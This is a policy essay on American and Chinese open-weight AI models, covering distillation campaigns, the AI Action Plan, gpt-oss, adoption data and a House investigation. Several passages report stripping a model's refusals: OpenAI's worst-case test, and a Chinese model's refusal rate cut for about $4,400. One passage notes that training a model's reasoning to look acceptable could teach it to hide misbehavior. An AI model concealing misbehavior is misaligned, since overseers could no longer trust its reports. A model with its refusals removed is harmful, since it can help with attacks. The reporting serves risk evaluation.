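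These numbers are large enough to matter. Anthropic's count for Moonshot is almost thirty times the number of examples DeepSeek used to teach Llama and Qwen models to reason. The labs also seem to have valued answers from the newest models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched to it within 24 hours. The Stack's *Stolen valor* describes research from August suggesting that Moonshot and Z.ai may have obtained reasoning that American companies hide from users.

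But the number of exchanges does not measure how much they improved the resulting model. Anthropic itself attributed the exchanges to the companies it accuses, partly from technical details of the requests, and it competes with those companies.

Several well-placed people think distillation explains only a small part of K3. Lambert wrote that it contributed "at most to a relatively small degree," and Uren reports that he expects it to matter less as training methods change. Dean Ball said that distillation could not explain away K3's performance. His statement carries some weight because he works for OpenAI, which has complained about Chinese distillation. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-testing company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones.

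The LessWrong post *On Kimi K3* expresses more suspicion of Moonshot but reaches a similar judgment. It says that distillation from Claude, probably including Fable, clearly contributed to K3's capabilities but clearly accounts for nowhere near all of them. One reason is that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index fell exactly on the trend for Chinese models. If a few weeks of copying Fable had transformed K3, its score should have been above that trend. The score does not rule out a steady benefit from distillation, though, because earlier Chinese models on the same trend may have had it too.

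Fedasiuk wants sanctions on labs that distill through fraud, but he thinks Washington overrates distillation. He accepts that it helps Chinese labs get a model started on reasoning. But he attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and he credits Moonshot itself for its work on teams of cooperating agents. He expects that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

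Events in November 2026 tested that prediction, after OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to copy. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion weights. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed the new safeguards for the delay. According to Constantin, a source told Reuters that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, and that the company had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead.

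This is better evidence than July's arguments because it shows what happened when one route became harder. Distillation was useful enough to the labs that losing some of it delayed them, but Moonshot soon found other models to distill from. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on November 23, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times that size. The reported delays rest on a few anonymous sources, none of whom says how many weeks of delay the safeguards alone caused.

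Losing access to chips appears more serious. Since November 19, data centers outside the United States have needed an American license to sell Chinese companies large amounts of computing on advanced American chips. According to the same reports, this could delay GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later. Moonshot, which rents computing abroad to train its models, expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Losing training capacity would probably hurt Moonshot less if its progress came mainly from copying.

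Moonshot's search for new teacher models also shows that American weights could become more valuable to Chinese labs if hosted models become harder to distill. Moonshot probably turned to Google's and Meta's hosted models, since Meta's open model, Muse Spark Open, scores well below K3.1 Pro. Google and Meta can tighten their safeguards as OpenAI and Anthropic did. If one of the four then published a model as strong as its hosted ones, Moonshot could distill it indefinitely because it wouldn't need an account that an American company could close.

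## What have the AI Action Plan and gpt-oss achieved?

The AI Action Plan gave White House support to American open-weight models, but it probably caused few of the releases that followed. OpenAI announced its plans for gpt-oss almost four months before the White House published the plan. The stronger models since then have come mostly from companies with commercial reasons to publish them. The federal programs are small or specialized in science.

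### What the plan says about open models

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), dated July 23, gives three practical reasons for supporting open models. Startups can build on them without depending on a closed provider. Businesses and governments can use them with data too sensitive to send to another company. Academics often need a model's weights, and sometimes its training data, to run rigorous experiments.

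The fourth reason is that open models could become global standards in research and in parts of business, so the White House concludes that they have "geostrategic value." This argument is about which country's models the rest of the world adopts, not what Chinese developers might learn from an American release.

The White House leaves the choice between an open and a closed release "fundamentally up to the developer" and gives the government the job of creating a supportive environment. It recommends five actions:

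- Help create a financial market for computing power. Large cloud companies often require long contracts that universities and startups can't afford. In a spot market, a university could buy a week of computing at that day's price.
- Work with technology companies to give researchers more computing, models, data and software through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot program for sharing such resources.
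- Build a permanent organization to run NAIRR.
- Publish a new national strategy for AI research.
- Have NTIA, the agency that reviewed open weights in 2024, bring companies and other interested groups together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to use open models.

Only the last of these mentions open models. The others could help someone train one, but none sets aside money or chips for a large American open model.

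The plan's section on open models still surprised people. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some in the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) also called the move a surprise, and a possible opportunity for middle powers like the United Kingdom. NTIA's 2024 report had been fairly positive about open models too, but Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models* points out that NTIA had much less power to set the agenda than the White House.

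### Open models and chip controls in the same plan

The same plan calls for tighter controls on chips. The White House wants to use location checks on advanced chips to keep them out of "countries of concern," and to involve intelligence agencies in enforcement. It also wants new controls on parts for chipmaking machines. If allies sell China goods that American companies may not, it suggests using tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to some foreign goods made with American technology.

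There are good reasons to treat chips and weights differently. The government has some chance of keeping a chip out of China, because a chip can be in only one data center at a time, but it has no chance of keeping out weights that anyone can download. Chip controls also limit what a Chinese company can do with an American model after downloading it.

A release weakens the chip controls by sparing the recipient a training run, so the effect depends on how much computing that run took. According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, training the larger version took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. DeepSeek had already spent 2.8 million hours on similar chips to train V3, which it published in December 2024. The release of gpt-oss therefore offered Chinese labs less computing than one of them had used on a single model eight months before. SemiAnalysis notes that the model card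 describes training with large-scale distillation. The 2.1 million hours probably leave out the computing used to train any models that gpt-oss was distilled from, so the figure somewhat understates what the release offered.

The two policies are therefore compatible as long as American open models are no better than what Chinese labs can already build or download. They would conflict if Anthropic released the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, because Chinese labs would get a frontier model without needing the chips to train one. The White House says elsewhere in the plan that it wants to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment," which such a release would allow. But the plan leaves the decision to Anthropic. The two policies are compatible in practice mainly because companies have their own reasons to keep their best models closed.

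The administration has been less consistent about chips than about open models. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 processors to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. In November 2026, the administration tightened controls with a license requirement for Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad.

### gpt-oss

OpenAI's return to open weights began after DeepSeek published R1 on January 20, 2025. Eleven days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. On March 31 he announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight model in the coming months.

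In June, Altman moved the launch of gpt-oss to later in the summer. On July 11, with the release planned for the following week, he postponed it again so that OpenAI could run more safety tests, pointing out that weights can't be taken back once they are released. OpenAI released the models on August 5, about three weeks later than planned.

OpenAI released two models:

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
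|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 117 billion | 21 billion |
| Weights active for each token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Layers | 36 | 24 |
| Small networks per layer | 128, of which 4 run | 32, of which 4 run |
| Longest text | 128,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| Memory needed | 80 gigabytes | 16 gigabytes |
| Comparable hosted model, according to OpenAI | o4-mini | o3-mini |

The number of active weights largely determines how much computing a model needs for each token. A common rule of thumb is two arithmetic operations per active weight. The larger gpt-oss model therefore needs about 10 billion operations per token, while a model that used all 117 billion weights would need 234 billion. All the weights still have to fit in memory because the next token may use different ones.

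Both gpt-oss models handle only text, and OpenAI trained them mostly on English, with an emphasis on science, mathematics and programming. Users can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, with higher settings giving better answers but taking longer.

In OpenAI's tests, the larger gpt-oss model matched or beat o4-mini at competitive programming, general problem solving and the use of software tools, and did better on health questions. But o4-mini was a small model from April 2025, and OpenAI's o3 was stronger. On August 7, two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI launched GPT-5 only as a hosted model. Artificial Analysis ranked the larger gpt-oss model as the best American open model at the time, but behind DeepSeek's R1 and one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, both much bigger.

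The gpt-oss models were weak on factual knowledge. According to the model card, the larger one made up answers 49 percent of the time in a test of questions about people, compared with 36 percent for o4-mini. Small models can generally store fewer facts, though users can partly compensate by connecting them to a search tool.

OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 license. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns to open source roots with new models* calls the license terms the biggest feature of the release and notes that many Chinese models already used the same license.

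### The worst-case test

The larger model passed OpenAI's main safety test, which assumed an unusually capable attacker. For the test, OpenAI removed the model's tendency to refuse and fine-tuned it on biology and hacking, using its own advanced training methods, which few attackers could match. Three independent groups of experts reviewed the procedure, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations.

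OpenAI also compared the altered model with other open models, including DeepSeek's R1. According to the model card, existing open models came close to the altered gpt-oss on most of the biology tests without any special training. This comparison measures marginal effect, the difference a release makes beyond what people can already download. OpenAI used it to study misuse, but a similar test could study competition by measuring how much further a Chinese lab's engineers get with the American model than with the best Chinese open model. OpenAI has not published such a test.

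The company also offered $500,000 in prizes to outsiders who found new safety problems. It published the models' written reasoning and had not trained that reasoning to look acceptable, because it believes such training could teach a model to hide misbehavior.

### Why OpenAI released it, and who used it

OpenAI's announcement never mentions China. OpenAI says it released the models because open models complement its hosted ones, speed up research, and help organizations and poorer countries that can't afford closed systems or need more control over them. The announcement does refer to models "created in the US" and to "democratic AI rails." The Decoder's *OpenAI releases its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 with GPT-oss* reports that Altman also called the release part of a "democratic" AI infrastructure. He was probably thinking of Chinese models as the alternative. Still,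 most of the announcement would make sense even if OpenAI had no foreign rivals.

OpenAI arranged wide distribution before the launch. Microsoft prepared a version of the smaller model for Windows, and cloud companies including Amazon offered both models. AI Sweden, the telecommunications company Orange and the data company Snowflake were early partners, and they tried uses such as running the models on their own machines and fine-tuning them on specialized data. OpenAI later built gpt-oss-safeguard from gpt-oss. It is a pair of models that check content against rules the user writes.

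The release of gpt-oss did not reverse the move toward Chinese models. Six months later, most new adaptations of open models were based on Qwen, according to a count cited by Sequoia Capital. Meanwhile, Alibaba's researchers were using gpt-oss to train a small Qwen model.

Larger models have since overtaken gpt-oss in ability, including the Chinese model Kimi K3 and the American model Ergo, from Amazon. But Ergo has more than nine times as many weights as the larger gpt-oss model, and K3 has almost 24 times as many, so neither can replace a model that runs on a single processor, let alone one that runs on a laptop. For those uses, gpt-oss competes with small models such as Meta's Muse Glimmer, which *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) gives as an example of an open model that fits on a personal device.

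### Federal money and the September bill

The first large federal grant for open models after the plan came on August 14, 2025. The National Science Foundation committed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million over five years to a project led by Ai2, the Seattle institute that publishes its training data and code along with its weights. The models are mainly for scientific research. The $152 million total is less than the $170 million that Stanford researchers estimated for the computing behind Llama 3.1 405B alone. It is enough to support useful research models, but not a series of competitors to K3.

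The Energy Department has a more ambitious program, the Genesis Open Models Initiative. It launched the initiative on August 7, 2026, according to DeepTech's *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型* (2026). The department plans to work with companies, national laboratories and universities on a series of open-weight models for science. The initiative shares its name with the Genesis Mission, Trump's program for using AI in research, which began in November 2025.

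In October 2026, companies including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission's consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). This is not a budget for open models, because the consortium works on a range of scientific challenges and credits for using closed models do not produce open ones.

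Science is also where an American open model could help Chinese labs most, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is much weaker there than the best American models. If the Energy Department published a model that was close to Fable 5.2 in science and mediocre at everything else, it would not change an overall ranking of open models, but Chinese labs might have no equivalent to download. The government could then be funding the type of release that supporters of limits worry about. If the department's models turn out to be narrower tools, such as ones that predict the properties of materials, other countries may well have similar ones.

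Congress has moved more slowly. Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on August 27, 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026). The House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade* (2026) lists it as H.R. 10152. The subcommittee passed the bill on September 1, and the next step was a vote in the full committee.

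Evans's office summarizes the bill in *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The Commerce Department would identify what keeps people from using American open models, work with companies and startups to remove those barriers, and develop policies to help the models compete. It would also assess models from foreign adversaries for security risks, censorship and accuracy, and publish how they compare with American open models on cost, performance and use.

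Only models that "U.S. persons" develop and make available would count as American. It's unclear how that would apply to an American startup's fine-tuned version of Qwen, which is a common kind of product.

The bill would produce better information, and perhaps more customers, for American open models, but the summary mentions no money or computing power to train them. The bill's prospects are also uncertain. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

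Officials were still asking for more American open models more than a year after the plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that developing such models was key to competing with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) supported similar calls the same day. In November, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that the United States still lacked a competitive open-weight alternative. Ergo came out eleven days later and made this finding less accurate, but the model was Amazon's work rather than the government's.

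### Did policy cause the American releases?

The plan was not the original cause of gpt-oss, since Altman had already announced the model in March. It probably didn't prompt the Ai2 grant either, which came only three weeks after the plan, because a foundation takes much longer than that to review a project of that size. The plan and gpt-oss probably look related because both were partly responses to DeepSeek.

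Meta's decisions are evidence against a strong effect. A week after the White House endorsed open models, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source." Meta had been the leading American publisher of open weights, but its next major model, Muse Spark, was closed when it launched in April 2026. Meta has since published Muse Spark Open, which scores well below the best Chinese models. The company seems to have based both decisions on its own competitive position.

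Nvidia was publishing its Nemotron models before the plan, and it has an obvious reason to continue because people who run open models need chips. Mitchell calls Nvidia a top American developer of open-weight models and reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met with Bessent during the dispute of summer 2026. Nvidia seems to have been trying to influence policy more than responding to it.

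Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, said before the plan that its first product would include a significant open-source component. It sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open models, and improving its own Inkling models gives customers more reason to pay for that service. Amazon has a similar motive because it rents out the computers on which many companies run open models.

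The most plausible effect of policy is the funding of Reflection AI. The startup raised $2 billion in October 2025, less than three months after the AI Action Plan, with Nvidia as the lead investor, and promised to publish the weights of frontier models. Investors would probably not have funded this if they had expected the government to forbid it. But the company's founders described DeepSeek and Qwen as their wake-up call, and the two strongest American open models at the end of 2026 came from Amazon and Thinking Machines.

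The AI Action Plan's main contribution was probably reassurance. A company deciding in late 2025 whether to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an open model could be fairly confident that the government would let it publish the result. Nobody can say how many projects depended on that confidence. That confidence weakened in August 2026, when officials said they might extend their testing framework to open models.

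### Why the best American models stay closed

The most important reason is that a developer that publishes its weights has to compete on price with every company that can run them. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, and the developer charges $15 per million tokens, which cost $5 to produce. It earns $10 per million and recovers its investment after selling 100 trillion tokens. If it publishes the weights, a cloud company with no training costs to recover can charge $6. If the developer matches that price, it earns $1 per million and has to sell 1,000 trillion tokens to recover its investment.

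A license like Moonshot's for K3 can protect some of that income. But it is hard to enforce abroad, and customers can run the model themselves without paying the developer.

Publishing a model's weights also helps domestic competitors. If Anthropic published Claude's weights, OpenAI could study and distill the model as easily as Moonshot could, and Anthropic would lose its advantage over both. A developer also can't fix a dangerous flaw in copies that other people hold. Legal risk may discourage smaller companies from publishing as well. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbor (legal protection for developers that meet certain conditions) to encourage American releases.

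These costs fall as a model ages. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, a model at the level of o4-mini was no longer its main source of income, and GPT-5 was two days away. OpenAI gave up little by publishing a comparable model, and gained some goodwill and some customers who might later pay for its hosted models.

Amazon and Nvidia have different incentives because they sell the computing that open models need. Amazon may also gain if open models push down the closed labs' prices, although as a major investor in Anthropic it would bear part of the loss.

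### What a ban would stop

A ban on all American open-weight releases would have stopped gpt-oss, Nemotron, the Inkling models, Muse Spark Open, Ergo and Ai2's research models. It would also have made the Energy Department's program pointless. It would not have changed Chinese labs' access to Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, because Anthropic and OpenAI never offered those models' weights.

Most of the models a ban would have stopped had good Chinese substitutes. When they were released, gpt-oss, Inkling and Ergo were all behind the best Chinese open model in general ability. This is because a company has the strongest reason to keep a model closed while nobody else has anything as good, which is also when its weights would help a Chinese lab most. Once rivals have caught up, the company loses less by publishing the weights, and the rivals learn less from them. Commercial interest therefore already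 prevents many of the releases a ban would be meant to prevent.

A narrower ban could apply only to models stronger than every Chinese open model. It would have blocked none of those three releases, but it could block later ones. A successor to Ergo could easily surpass K3.1 Pro, especially if the new chip limits delay Moonshot's next model. The ban would mainly constrain Amazon and Nvidia, which might otherwise release such a model openly. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably keep theirs closed even without a law.

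## Do Chinese open models make American openness necessary?

The popularity of Chinese open models is a good reason for the United States to have competitive open models of its own, but it does not require American companies to publish their most capable ones. Many American businesses already run Chinese models. Most could probably switch fairly quickly if a comparable American model existed, and American releases matter mainly because they can provide one.

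The argument for American openness usually has four steps:

1. Some developers need a model they can download, and they choose the best one available.
2. The best ones are now Chinese.
3. Tools, engineers' skills and technical standards grow up around the models people use, and those models carry values that their developers trained into them.
4. The United States therefore needs strong open models of its own, or its companies and much of the world will come to depend on China.

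The Manhattan Institute calls Chinese labs the global default for open-weight AI. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) makes the fullest case that this leads to dependence, comparing Chinese models to the telecommunications equipment Huawei sold around the world.

### Do developers pick the best model they can download?

Price often matters as much as quality. SuperCLUE, a Chinese group that ranks models, estimates that Chinese models typically cost users about a fifth as much as foreign ones (The Wire China, 2025). In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored the same on the Intelligence Index. K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, according to the USCC, a congressional advisory commission.

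The most popular download may also be a specialized tool. In late 2025, the most downloaded model on Hugging Face with more than three billion weights was a video-captioning model that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had fine-tuned from a small Qwen model.

The United States has more open models than China. Using data from Epoch AI, the USCC counted 622 American models and 337 Chinese ones by the end of 2025. Chinese developers have gained users because their models are cheap, capable, and often less restrictively licensed.

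### Adoption in science

The most careful study of adoption covers scientific papers. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched the full text of 21 million articles for the names of language models, then trained classifiers to exclude papers where the name meant something else ("Solar" usually refers to the sun) or where the researchers mentioned a model without using it. That left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

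About 40 percent of these papers use a single family of models, such as GPT or Qwen. Those single-family papers are the best evidence of preference, because researchers who compare many models will include the popular ones anyway. The table gives shares for the first half of 2026.

| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI, closed) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
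| Qwen (Alibaba) | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama (Meta) | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma (Google, open) | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, open) | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | 0.1% | 4.8% |

GPT's share of the single-family papers has fallen by almost half from 80.9 percent in 2023. Open models reached 44.0 percent in 2026, and Chinese families made up about three fifths of that.

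But much of the growth came from China itself. Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote about a quarter of the 2026 sample and accounted for 44 percent of the rise in open-weight use since 2023. Dunivin's adjusted estimates for 2026 show how differently the two groups choose:

| Researchers | Used a Chinese open model | Used another open model |
|---|---|---|
| At a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% |
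| No visible link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% |

Outside China, scientists who wanted an open model chose a non-Chinese one about twice as often as a Chinese one. This suggests that they don't choose by ranking alone, and that habit, language and trust probably matter too. The figures are somewhat out of date, because papers published in early 2026 often report work from 2025, before K3 and GLM-5.2 existed. The classifier that detects use was right about 89 percent of the time, so small differences between model families are unreliable.

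Jin and colleagues' finding that American and Chinese researchers engage with Chinese models at similar rates seems to contradict this. But they tracked references to models, and a paper can refer to Qwen only to compare it with something else. Qwen's two columns in the first table show how much the difference between referring to a model and relying on it matters. American scientists may well test Qwen about as often as Chinese scientists do while relying on it much less.

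### Forks, downloads and tokens

Jin and colleagues also counted forks, which are copies of a code repository that developers make to modify it. Developers in both countries took up new open models at similar rates right after release, but growth leveled off sooner among Americans. Around major American policy events such as new chip controls, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per repository for Chinese-linked language-model projects and by 0.012 for American-linked ones. Chip controls may therefore have pushed Chinese developers toward open models, although other events in the same weeks could have contributed. A fork shows that someone wanted to work on the code, but not that a business depends on the model.

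Download counts favor China more clearly. The USCC cites a finding that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face in August 2025. By that winter, seven of the ten most downloaded large models were Chinese. But downloads are a crude measure of use, because an automated testing system may fetch the same file thousands of times, while a company can download a model once and use it to serve millions of customers.

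Token counts from the marketplace OpenRouter measure actual use, but only on that service. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60 percent of the tokens in American requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The data leave out companies that run models on their own machines, which makes Chinese models look less common than they are. But they also leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and OpenRouter's customers want to compare prices, so the 60 percent figure probably overstates the open-weight share of all American AI use, perhaps by a lot.

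The most quoted figure, that 80 percent of American startups build on Chinese base models, is also the weakest. The USCC attributes it to a rough estimate by one partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and investors see an unusual sample of companies.

The data show that developers who want cheap or adaptable models use Chinese ones heavily, but not that most American AI runs on Chinese weights.

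### The House investigation

On November 20, 2026, two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report. Their staff had spent seven months examining three companies through documents, briefings and written answers.

| Company | Chinese models | Use | Switching |
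|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customized versions of Qwen | An assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day, and summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls a day | No estimate |
| DoorDash | 25 model families, each costing at least $5,000 to run | Various | Up to six months for one embedded model, almost at once for most others |
| Anysphere | Kimi K2.5 | Base for Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor | Exploring a phase-out |

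Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Anysphere trained Kimi further on code and sold the result under its own name. Customers learned that it was built on Kimi only after an outside developer identified the base model. Anysphere told the committees that it might drop Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk," but it has made no decision and set no timetable, according to Constantin's *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (2026).

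The chairmen concluded that cost, customization and near-frontier performance drive adoption, and that American developers offer nothing as good for the money. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the best American open model came tenth in the latest ranking the chairmen reviewed, behind six Chinese models. That ranking predates Ergo.

The chairmen argue that Beijing is deliberately using low prices to make customers dependent on Chinese models. They cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence." Researchers at a Chinese state academy described the method as cheap exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding." The chairmen say that leading Chinese labs sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds and subsidized computing. They also see new licenses,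 such as Moonshot's for K3, as a sign that the labs have begun to charge for what they used to give away.

Their main comparison is with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecommunications equipment makers. A House committee warned about the companies' equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to pay to remove it. Sharma puts the approved cost at $4.98 billion, up from a first appropriation of $1.9 billion, and says the work is still unfinished after six years.

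The DoorDash evidence fits this comparison badly, because a company that can replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately is not in the position of a rural carrier with Huawei radios on its towers. The six-month estimate covers one model inside a larger system. The $5,000 threshold is low for a company of DoorDash's size, so some of the 25 model families may be little more than experiments. The committees call the three companies illustrative, so their experience can't be treated as an average.

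The chairmen are more convincing about hidden use of Chinese models. They point out that someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. A Cursor customer who wanted to avoid Chinese models would have needed to know that Composer 2 was built on one.

The committees also cite a September 2026 advisory in which three federal agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns against American models. They cite a Forbes report that American companies earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese labs. They warn that the newest open model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, can build complete cyberattack tools by itself. Cutting the model's refusal rate from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent cost an estimated $4,400.

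The chairmen make 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones:

- Build an American open-weight AI initiative.
- Set a standard for tracing where models come from.
- Create an "AI bill of materials," which would tell buyers what models a product contains.
- Bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.
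- Evaluate Chinese models systematically.

The chairmen see China as the main threat, and the first recommendation is to encourage more American open-weight releases rather than limit them. They worry about what Americans will use if no American weights are public.

### Do tools, skills and standards follow the model?

So far, engineers' tools and skills are only loosely tied to the model they use. Much of the software for running open models works with many model families. One such program is vLLM, which is free and which Jin and colleagues found can serve two to four times as many requests at similar speed. An engineer who learns to run Qwen on vLLM can use most of the same skills with Ergo.

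Adaptations are harder to move because a fine-tuned model is a change to one set of weights. A company that switches models has to repeat the training on the new one and test it again. Jin and colleagues found that the best adaptations of open models repeatedly matched or beat the original releases, especially among small models. Most new adaptations now start from Chinese models, so newcomers have more ready-made adaptations of Chinese models to choose from. This gives Chinese developers an advantage, though each new generation of models makes many existing adaptations obsolete.

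Sharma is most concerned about hardware. In August 2025, DeepSeek released a model that used an unusual number format and said it had designed the format for the next generation of Chinese chips. When DeepSeek released another model in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on the first day. If enough people built software around such models, Chinese chips could become the natural choice for running them, much as Nvidia's programming tools keep customers on Nvidia chips. But Sharma concedes that moving a Chinese model to American chips still takes only days, and that no model has become a standard yet.

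Chinese companies also sell or give away much of what customers need besides the model, such as cloud computing and training. Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt and has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. Alibaba uses free Qwen models to attract customers to its paid cloud service. Customers who use these services along with the model will find it harder to switch than those who only download the model. Releasing better American weights would not match those offers by itself, and Sharma wants the United States to add affordable computing and financing.

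To avoid depending on one country, the developers of Southeast Asia's main regional models have already built on both American and Chinese base models. They can do this only while both countries publish good open models.

### Values inside the weights

A model's training affects which subjects it avoids and how it describes disputed events. The USCC warns that Chinese models may censor topics to satisfy Beijing, and cites a National Institute of Standards and Technology finding that DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable to cyber risks than comparable American ones. The House committees cite independent research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive subject.

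How much this matters depends on the job. Airbnb's summaries of complaints about broken boilers are unlikely to touch on Taiwan, but a history tutor would run into the problem every day. A coding assistant could write a security flaw that nobody notices. Companies can test downloaded weights for as long as they like and use fine-tuning to remove unwanted behavior they find, but testing may miss a fault that only rare prompts trigger.

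An American alternative would help only people who chose it. It would also reflect its developer's values, which a government in Jakarta or Cairo might not share either.

### Data from Chinese factories

The USCC's March 2026 paper, by the policy analyst Ngor Luong, describes two feedback loops. In the first, developers download open models, improve them and share the results, so that each lab can build on the others' work. In the second, factories, warehouses and robots use small versions of these models and produce data that nobody could collect from the internet. Developers use that data to train better industrial models, which factories then use for more difficult work.

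One factory in Guangdong used AI and high-definition cameras to improve its quality checks, which cut equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saved more than 1 million renminbi (about $140,000) a year. The saving is modest, but China has far more factories that could do the same than any other country. Luong also cites Nvidia researchers who argue that small models can do most of the routine work in AI systems at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of frontier models. Small models need few advanced chips, so American chip controls do little to slow this kind of progress.

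Luong acknowledges obstacles. Chinese law restricts the sharing of personal data, and Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie wrote in April 2025 that the country's best data was "fragmented and scattered." The Guangdong factory is evidence that AI can be useful in manufacturing, but not that the factory's data improved anyone else's model.

Even if Luong is right, American openness would do little about the second loop, because a Chinese factory collects the same data whether its model came from Alibaba or Meta. Withholding American weights would not help either, because Chinese factories can already use Qwen. The United States could respond by getting its own factories to use AI, which cheap American open models might make easier. Releases matter more to the first loop, because developers who improve an American model often publish their improvements, which Americans can then use.

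### The file and the next version

Much of the disagreement about dependence comes from failing to distinguish the weights a company already has from those it hopes to get next year. Alibaba cannot switch off Airbnb's copies of Qwen, so Airbnb's assistant would keep answering guests as before even if Alibaba stopped publishing models, whether by choice or on Beijing's orders.

Huawei's customers were more exposed than users of Chinese open models because they needed Huawei's spare parts and software updates. Sharma nevertheless thinks the important lesson of Huawei applies to AI. Nobody has publicly confirmed that China used a backdoor in Huawei equipment for espionage, and Huawei's power came from being the supplier that everyone had to return to. Countries that build on Chinese models similarly depend on "the next release they don't have."

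The cost of losing that release varies. Airbnb could probably summarize support calls with its present model for years. Cursor competes with tools built on the latest Claude and GPT models, so it would suffer within months. By Mozilla's estimate, the length of the tasks that the best open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months. If that continued, then after a year without updates the newest open models would handle tasks

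2^(12 / 3.9) ≈ 8.4

times as long as Cursor's old one could.

A company in that position would look for another supplier. If Moonshot alone stopped publishing, Cursor could turn to Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai. It would need a supplier outside China only if they all stopped, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Before December 2026, the best American replacement was far behind. Now Cursor could build on Ergo, which trails K3.1 Pro by about three months. American open models therefore protect even companies that never download them, because those companies could switch if they lost access to Chinese models.

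Free downloads also earn Chinese labs little directly, as Airbnb and DoorDash show, so skeptics can reasonably doubt that a lab gains much power from unknown users who pay it nothing. But popularity can bring in paying customers. Sharma reports that Moonshot's revenue from its paid service tripled after it released K3.

Another objection is that American closed models are still the best, as Hedlin acknowledges while arguing for American open ones. Customers satisfied with a hosted service can use Claude or GPT and don't need Chinese weights. This objection is more convincing for a law firm in Chicago than for a foreign government. The government may think it riskier to depend on a hosted American model than on a downloaded copy of Qwen, because Washington can end access overnight, as its June order against Fable 5 showed.

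### The Hugging Face investigation
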